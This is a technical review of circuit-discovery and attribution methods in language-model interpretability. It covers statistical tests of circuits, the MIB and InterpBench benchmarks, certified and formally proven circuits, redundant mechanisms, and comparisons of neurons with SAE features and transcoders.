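Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into a formal test. They built 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each reached a chosen size. A circuit passes their *sufficiency* test if it is more faithful than at least 96 of the 100, which is enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. The published IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% as many edges as the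 whole model.

Their *partial necessity* test asks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. All four published circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but a circuit for completing Python documentation failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because under counterfactual ablation, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Similarly, disabling 26 heads had done more harm than disabling all 144.

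Three stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal. *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to outscore each other about equally often. *Independence* requires the model's scores after the circuit is removed to be unrelated to the full model's scores. *Minimality* requires every edge in the circuit to matter more than edges added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
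|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (repeating earlier text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The minimality failures were substantial, as Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and half of the greater-than edges with little loss of faithfulness. The equivalence failures are harder to interpret, because that test counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half of the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with few prompts.

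A random set of whole components is a weak control, because some components matter for nearly every task. Li and Subramani found that circuits of components recurred across the prompts of a task but differed little between tasks, since they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits of neurons differed between tasks, but also between prompts of the same task. Removing another task's circuit is therefore a useful second control.

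A different control keeps the method and randomises the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the model with random weights. If $T$ is the result's score, such as faithfulness, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{observed}}}{B + 1}$$

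With 20 copies, none of which matches the real model, this gives 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applies the test to probes. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Random layers preserve much of the information in the word embeddings, so a probe can succeed even when the network has computed nothing useful. Beating random weights is still an easy test for a circuit. A stricter version randomises only some layers or uses a partly trained model.

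### Models with a known circuit

Researchers check whether a method has found the right units, which neither control shows, by testing it on models whose circuits they know in advance, such as those compiled with Tracr. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses transformers that are trained rather than compiled. The training rewards a model for responding to patches as a specified program would, and penalises any effect from units outside the intended circuit.

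MIB includes one InterpBench model and scores methods on it by AUROC, the probability that a true circuit edge ranks above an edge outside the circuit. The table lists Arad and colleagues' AUROC scores alongside the circuit-model distance (lower is better) on a natural model.

| Method | InterpBench AUROC | Distance, IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
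| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All the methods beat chance on the known circuit, but their ranking there didn't hold on GPT-2. EAP with mean ablation came second on InterpBench but was by far the worst of the four on GPT-2. The small differences in the first column may not mean much, because they come from only one artificial model.

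These models also lack much of what makes natural ones difficult. Interactions between units are rare in Tracr models, and InterpBench's training penalises the backup units that are common in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues object in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) that such benchmarks assume a single right answer. The objection is weaker if training has removed the alternatives, but then the benchmark can't test how well a method works when they exist.

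Bayat Makou and colleagues used a less exact kind of known answer. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, without specifying which units should do either. Direct ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six models, and the circuits the researchers then extracted differed accordingly. This approach lets the model learn its own way of computing each rule, but it tests only whether a method can tell two mechanisms apart.

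### Certificates and proofs

Two methods from 2026 offer guarantees instead of estimates. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit will survive small changes to the prompt set. Their procedure deletes each prompt with probability $p$, runs an ordinary discovery method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge that appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs is certified in, one that is absent from more than $\tau$ is certified out, and the procedure abstains on the rest. The decisions hold for up to $r$ added, removed or replaced prompts, where

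$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Changing $r$ prompts does not affect a run that deletes all $r$ of them, which happens with probability $p^r$, so the changes can shift an edge's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ therefore stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the guarantee covers a single change, which could lower an edge's rate from 95% to 55%. A majority of runs would still include the edge, but repeating the certification on the changed prompts might lead to an abstention. Covering 59 changes at the same $\tau$ requires deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run, and so requires a large dataset.

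Saving intermediate results keeps the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single discovery run. With EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the ordinary ones' 100% accuracy with 58% fewer edges for IOI and 75% fewer for greater-than. Anani and colleagues tuned $p$ and $\tau$ for each task and reported the best setting, which probably overstates the advantage of certified circuits. The certificate covers only stability, so if a gradient method underestimates an important edge on every prompt, the procedure will still certify that the edge doesn't belong in the circuit.

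In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit is faithful over a continuous range of inputs. They join the circuit to a copy of the full model and use a verification program to bound the largest possible difference between the two outputs. A similar proof covers every replacement value that a range of inputs could produce, rather than just a mean or zero.

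The proofs take far longer than sampling. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, sampling took 0.31 seconds, but only 19% of the circuits it found stayed within the permitted error over the whole input range. Proven circuits took 612 seconds to find and averaged 16 neurons instead of 13. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the time rose from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes. All the experiments used small vision models, and current verifiers cannot handle large language models.

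Hadad and colleagues also show why removing edges one at a time is a weak test of minimality. Suppose a circuit combines three units by exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One unit carries $x_2$ and the other two carry $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any single unit makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves it right. Pruning one unit at a time is certain to avoid this problem only if adding units never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. That condition doesn't generally hold for language models under the usual tests, since adding a unit such as a negative name mover can make a circuit worse.

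### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that passes all these checks may not be the only explanation of the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could test every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

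Chen and colleagues looked for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2. They trained a program to select a sparse circuit, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about twice as many as random sets of those sizes would share. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They conclude that the model normally supports the task through several mechanisms at once.

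Their own results leave some doubt about whether the second circuit is an independent mechanism in the intact model. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, close to guessing between two names. If the second circuit were independent, it should still have been able to do the task. Perhaps both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or perhaps the second works only when the rest of the model is inactive. A search over thousands of edges may find combinations that can do the task but that the model does not use.

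The evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues is easier to interpret. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts made of common or rare tokens. Edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, although the circuits looked specialised. In models above 70M parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Their test could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. Even so, a researcher who compared only the lists of edges would have wrongly reported a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

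Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as IOI prompts with different numbers of people, and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on the other. Unstable circuit discovery could also cause these failures. Testing transfer between two circuits found on separate samples of the same variant would help control for this. The number of alternative circuits may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families, and found alternatives more often when the model had low confidence in its answer.

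These results weaken the claim to have located *the* cause of a behaviour, but they don't undermine the measured effects of patching. Several circuits may account for the behaviour equally well, in which case the accurate conclusion is that each is sufficient under the ablation used.

More interventions can narrow the choice between equally faithful circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a model in which either of two units, A or B, is enough to make the output 1. Both units copy the input, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful, and choosing the smallest still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. But if the input is 0 and an experimenter sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, while the circuit {B} still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. The right interventions are much harder to find in a language model,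 because a redundant route may operate only in certain contexts.

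## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Papers that introduce an attribution method usually test it on models and prompts of their own choosing, so their scores are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, fixes the models, prompts, counterfactual inputs and metrics. It has two tracks, one that scores circuits and one that scores methods for locating a particular concept within a model's activations.

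### Circuits on the benchmark

MIB covers GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the artificial InterpBench model. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is stated in the prompt, and ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a challenge version. Each task includes only the models that can do it reasonably well, so GPT-2 small appears only for IOI. MIB also has a private test set, which for IOI contains new names and objects, to discourage tuning methods to the test data.

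The table shows the circuit-model distance (CMD, lower is better) for Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues added the last row in 2026.

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Attribution patching, whole nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
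| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Information flow routes select an edge when the vector written by one component closely resembles the vector read by the next. They do not estimate a causal effect, and they did much worse than the gradient methods. Circuits of whole nodes also did badly, largely because of how MIB counts their size.

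Mueller and colleagues concluded that EAP-IG with varying inputs was the best method overall. Its advantage is clearest on the circuit performance ratio (CPR, higher is better), where it beat plain EAP on all eleven combinations of model and task. The results were more mixed on CMD, where lower is better. Adding integrated gradients to EAP reduced CMD from 0.15 to 0.02 for IOI in Qwen, but increased it from 0.09 to 0.14 for multiple choice in Llama. Methods that used counterfactual activations to find circuits did better than those that used mean activations, but MIB also uses counterfactual activations to test the circuits, which favours the counterfactual methods.

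Uniform gradient sampling learns a mask by training a weight for every edge so that the circuit keeps the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. It was competitive on IOI, with a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen, but its CMD was 0.20 for multiple choice in Qwen. It needed too much memory for the two larger models.

RelP ties with plain EAP on MIB in Arora and colleagues' table, with an average of 0.08, although they describe RelP as the best attribution method on that benchmark. Averaging the rounded scores puts EAP very slightly ahead, at 0.080 against 0.084 (lower is better). RelP has the best score outright only on ARC challenge. It ties for best on IOI and arithmetic, and on ARC easy it does worse than both EAP and EAP-IG with varying inputs. The RelP scores come from the best of several variants, which may not be the version they used for neurons. RelP and EAP both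 match the accuracy of the integrated-gradient methods with a single backward pass.

Scores on IOI and arithmetic are now too close to perfect to separate the leading methods. The multiple-choice task leaves more room for improvement, but its private test set has only 50 questions, so small differences may be noise.

### Combining and filtering scores

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on these baselines, and three teams entered the circuit track. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, another method that learns a mask. Their hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores. The table gives the CPR for each.

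| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

About three quarters of the hybrid's gain comes from GPT-2 small, and the hybrid's average CMD was 0.03, the same as the baseline's. The hybrid therefore found circuits that do the task more strongly but match the model no more closely. It also requires a search for good settings, then 1,000 training steps for each combination of model and task. Simple averaging takes little extra work, but it produced no gain on average and did considerably worse on multiple choice.

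After discarding edges whose scores changed sign between resamples, Nikankin and colleagues reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the remainder with the edges whose scores had the largest absolute values. On eight of the nine combinations of task and model that Arad and colleagues report, the resulting CMD scores are within 0.01 of those for EAP-IG with varying inputs. The exception is multiple choice in Llama, where CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. Arad and colleagues, who organised the shared task, nevertheless call the CMD scores especially strong. CPR improved on some tasks, including from 2.08 to 2.39 for IOI in Llama.

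Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored complete paths instead of edges. Patching the edge from one MLP to the next changes the second MLP's output, and that change spreads to everything after it. Their method passes the change along only one path, recomputing each component on that path with the altered output of the one before. Since there are far too many paths to test them all, the search starts at the logits and works backwards, extending only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold.

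On IOI in GPT-2 small, this gave a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24, close to the best results. It also recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand, but only 47.6% of the edges. In Qwen, the CMD was 0.57, not much better than the 0.72 of a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect their search found too few edges in the deeper model.

### Locating a variable

MIB's second track starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might represent whether to carry a one. To test whether a set of features holds this variable, the experimenter replaces their values with those from "30+47", where there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

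*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses examples of the variable to learn which directions in an activation vector hold it. The other methods train a mask to choose among predefined units, which can be the vector's own dimensions, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or SAE features. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Units | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Carried one | Continent of a city |
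|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 94 | 77 | 54 | 75 |
| The vector's own dimensions | 86 | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| SAE features | 80 | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| Principal components | 65 | 53 | 37 | 62 |
| The whole vector | 77 | 46 | 35 | 53 |

DAS did best, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions for the variable in question. More surprisingly, SAE features did no better than ordinary dimensions. Mueller and colleagues call these dimensions "neurons", but most of them are coordinates of the residual stream, so we can't infer from this result how SAE features compare with the neurons inside an MLP. The score also doesn't measure how many units the mask keeps or whether a person can interpret them, which are two of the main reasons for using SAEs.

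Some of these variables are easier to find than others. Swapping the whole vector at the best layer scores 100% for the answer letter, because the model has already computed the letter by that layer. For the answer's position, the best layer scores 68% with the whole vector, 65% with SAE features and 91% with DAS. Every method had difficulty finding the carried 1 in arithmetic, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent it at all.

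One team entered this track of the shared task. It added nonlinear functions to DAS during training, which raised the score for continents from 75% to 84% but barely changed the score for the carry-the-one variable. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find a variable that the model does not use, so these gains need further checks.

### Neurons against SAE features

Neither track compares MLP neurons with learned features as parts of a circuit. Arora and colleagues made this comparison on the subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. They built separate circuits from MLP neurons, from the coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, and from SAE features of those outputs and the residual stream. They ranked the units by integrated gradients, varying the activations in ten steps, and kept the highest-scoring ones. To test a circuit,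 they replaced the units of the same kind outside it with their average values.

Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates at a similar level of faithfulness and completeness, even though each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the special role that the nonlinearity gives to individual neurons. The attribution scores fit this explanation, since a few neurons had very large scores and most had small ones. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread through the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

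Circuits found with integrated gradients still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes or halves parts of the gradient, closed this gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the circuits of SAE features only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream. It is unclear why RelP helped neurons more. One possible reason is that credit for a neuron has to pass through every later MLP's gates and activation functions, where RelP's rules matter most, but this is also true of many SAE features.

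The conclusions held when Arora and colleagues scored each prompt without a counterfactual, and when they tested the circuits with zero ablation. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of neurons again needed about one hundredth as many units as circuits of MLP outputs, and were competitive with circuits of SAE features, although the Gemma experiments used only integrated gradients.

A circuit of 200 neurons gives only a partial account of the behaviour, because it also depends on the attention heads, which all run normally but are not listed in the circuit. However, the SAE circuits could include error terms, which make them look better than they are, as they did in Pythia-70M.

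Some of the neurons have understandable roles. For prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", the most important neurons at the subject are in the middle layers, and several distinguish singular from plural nouns. The most important neurons at the last word are mostly in late layers and relate to the form of the verb. Automatically generated descriptions often missed these roles. For example, one neuron fires negatively on plural subjects such as "they", but its description mentions only "direct references to objects or concepts".

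Arora and colleagues also scored the connections between neurons. Suppose a source neuron contributes $c_{s \to t}$ to a target neuron whose activation is $h_t$ and whose RelP score is $R_t$. The weight of the edge is

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{c_{s \to t}}{h_t}\,R_t$$

If the source supplies 0.6 of the target's total activation of 2.0 and the target's score is 0.5, the flow is (0.6 / 2.0) × 0.5 = 0.15. The best version counted only direct connections, excluding credit that passed through other MLPs. It reached over 80% faithfulness with what the paper describes as about $10^5$ edges, or 10% of the candidates.

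These figures do not quite agree. The paper starts from 1,000 neurons and up to $5 \times 10^5$ possible edges, and 10% of those edges is 50,000. The count of $10^5$ would be right if each pair of neurons were counted twice, once in each direction, but only one direction is possible. By either count, the circuit has 50 to 100 edges per candidate neuron, far too many for a person to read.

### Why Pythia-70M gave a different answer

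In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the same behaviour, but fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms to account for most of it. In the newer Llama result, SAE features do not have this advantage and perform about as well as neurons.

Much of the change probably comes from the choice of activation, because the earlier study counted MLP output coordinates as neurons. The earlier circuits also had to account for attention outputs and the residual stream, not just the MLPs. The attribution method also mattered, since neurons performed slightly worse in Llama with integrated gradients alone.

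The choice of model may matter too. Llama is over 100 times as large as Pythia-70M and has gated MLPs, which Arora and colleagues suggest could let a model store more features without using more neurons at once. Their experiments do not separate this from the other explanations. Running RelP on the entries of $h$ in Pythia-70M, with the attention heads left intact, would show how much of the original gap was due to the model.

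### The Dallas case with neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated the analysis behind the best-known attribution graph, in which a model derives Texas from Dallas before outputting Austin. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and used RelP to attribute the sum of the five highest logits to neurons. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum.

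This gave 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 by hand because their descriptions seemed meaningful. They sorted these into six groups that match the ones in the original graph:

| Group | Neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | None listed |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "is" when referring to state capitals |
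| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the six neurons in the "State" group did not change the top answer, perhaps because they have little effect or because other neurons carry the same information.

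The similarity to the original graph is striking, since the model and units are different. But the researchers knew the original groups when they chose the 23 neurons, and they left the other 234 unexplained. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many positions, reasoning that these carry no task-specific information. A neuron can be active on every task and still be necessary for this one, so it would be useful to ablate the 12 and check whether the task depends on them.

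A test across all 50 questions in the dataset is less open to this objection. The researchers scaled the highest-scoring neuron in the "Say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal activation. On most questions, scaling this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

Their study of addition includes a better control. For each possible last digit of a sum, they found at least one neuron whose attribution score closely tracked whether the sum ended in that digit. They then looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found clear cases only for 2 and 5, which divide 10, and one for 4 that was really the neuron for 2. So the method did not find a neuron for every pattern they tested.

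### The case for transcoders

The comparison in Llama was with SAEs, which advocates of transcoders can reasonably object are not the strongest alternative. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders and SAEs on a model in which only a few MLP neurons are active at a time, so the researchers know exactly which vectors add up to the MLP's output. A transcoder had 3.8 times less error than an SAE, and its directions were considerably closer to the true ones. However, the correct answer in this test is a set of neurons, so reading the neurons directly would have given a perfect score.

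Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but their comparison left out weakly active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski made a closer comparison between per-layer transcoders and each layer's most active neurons, mostly in Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama models. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

Transcoders were better at reconstructing the MLP's output and at representing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron in Gemma 3 4B that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the features and none of the neurons. This advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained, since the figure was only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B. Transcoder features were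 also easier to interpret over their full range of activation, although neurons were about as easy to interpret when an AI judge saw only the texts that activated each unit most strongly.

Other results favoured neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced every MLP with its most active neurons and trained a linear correction for each layer, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than when transcoders replaced the MLPs. This test gave neurons an advantage, because the correction was trained partly to match the original predictions, while the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct MLP outputs. Neurons also matched or beat transcoders at detecting the concepts in 113 standard classification tasks, though detecting a concept does not establish a causal role.

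Transcoder features and individual neurons may be less different than they seem. About two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, 58% to 83% of all transcoder feature activations came from features that closely match a single neuron. These features typically fired about a third as often as the neuron, so they may capture only its clearer uses. In the early layers, far fewer of the features in attribution graphs matched a neuron. Transcoders therefore add the most in early layers and for concepts that no single neuron represents.

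Shabalin and Piotrowski also built attribution graphs from neurons with RelP and compared their replacement scores with those of transcoder graphs on 30 prompts. With the same number of active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons in the practical range of 10 to 100 units per token, but TopK transcoders did not. However, a high replacement score does not show that a graph predicts the effects of interventions on the original model.

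No published experiment compares neurons with *cross-layer* transcoders under the same attribution method. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B would be suitable models because both have open cross-layer transcoders. A fair test would score both kinds of unit with RelP on the same prompts, report results with and without error nodes, and compare the predicted effects with the measured effects of interventions on the original model. It would also include a task with several steps, because a cross-layer transcoder might skip some of them.

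### The methods side by side

The table brings together results from different models and tasks, so the entries under "Best evidence" are not a ranking.

| Method | Units | Cost | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Any | One run per unit and prompt pair | Exact effect of changing one unit | Misses units that can replace each other |
| Attribution patching, EAP | Any unit or edge | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Median error of about 4% for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M | Larger errors on the most important heads |
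| EAP-IG | Edges | Several backward passes | Best overall in the original MIB tests | Selected edges vary with prompts and settings |
| Hessian correction | Heads, SAE features | Extra passes for each corrected unit | Cut the error on top heads from 19.8% to 3.5% for IOI in Llama 3.1 8B | Little gain on factual recall, and slower than patching for neurons |
| GIM | Any unit or edge | About the same as attribution patching | Highest average CPR among methods its developers could run on every MIB task | Usually less accurate for single heads |
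| RelP | Any, including neurons | About the same as attribution patching | About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B | Needs suitable rules for each architecture, and may ignore changes in attention |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoder features | Training the transcoders, then one backward pass per node | Swapping state features changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" | Reconstruction errors, and steps that may differ from the model's |
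| Learned masks | Edges | Training for each task | Part of the hybrid ensemble with the best CPR in the shared task | Tuning and memory use |
| Activation and probe rankings | Learned features | Saved activations and labels | Raised sentiment steering success from 38% to 66% | Do not measure causal effects |
| DAS | Learned directions in one vector | Training for each variable and location | Best baseline for locating variables on MIB | Needs a hypothesis about the variable |
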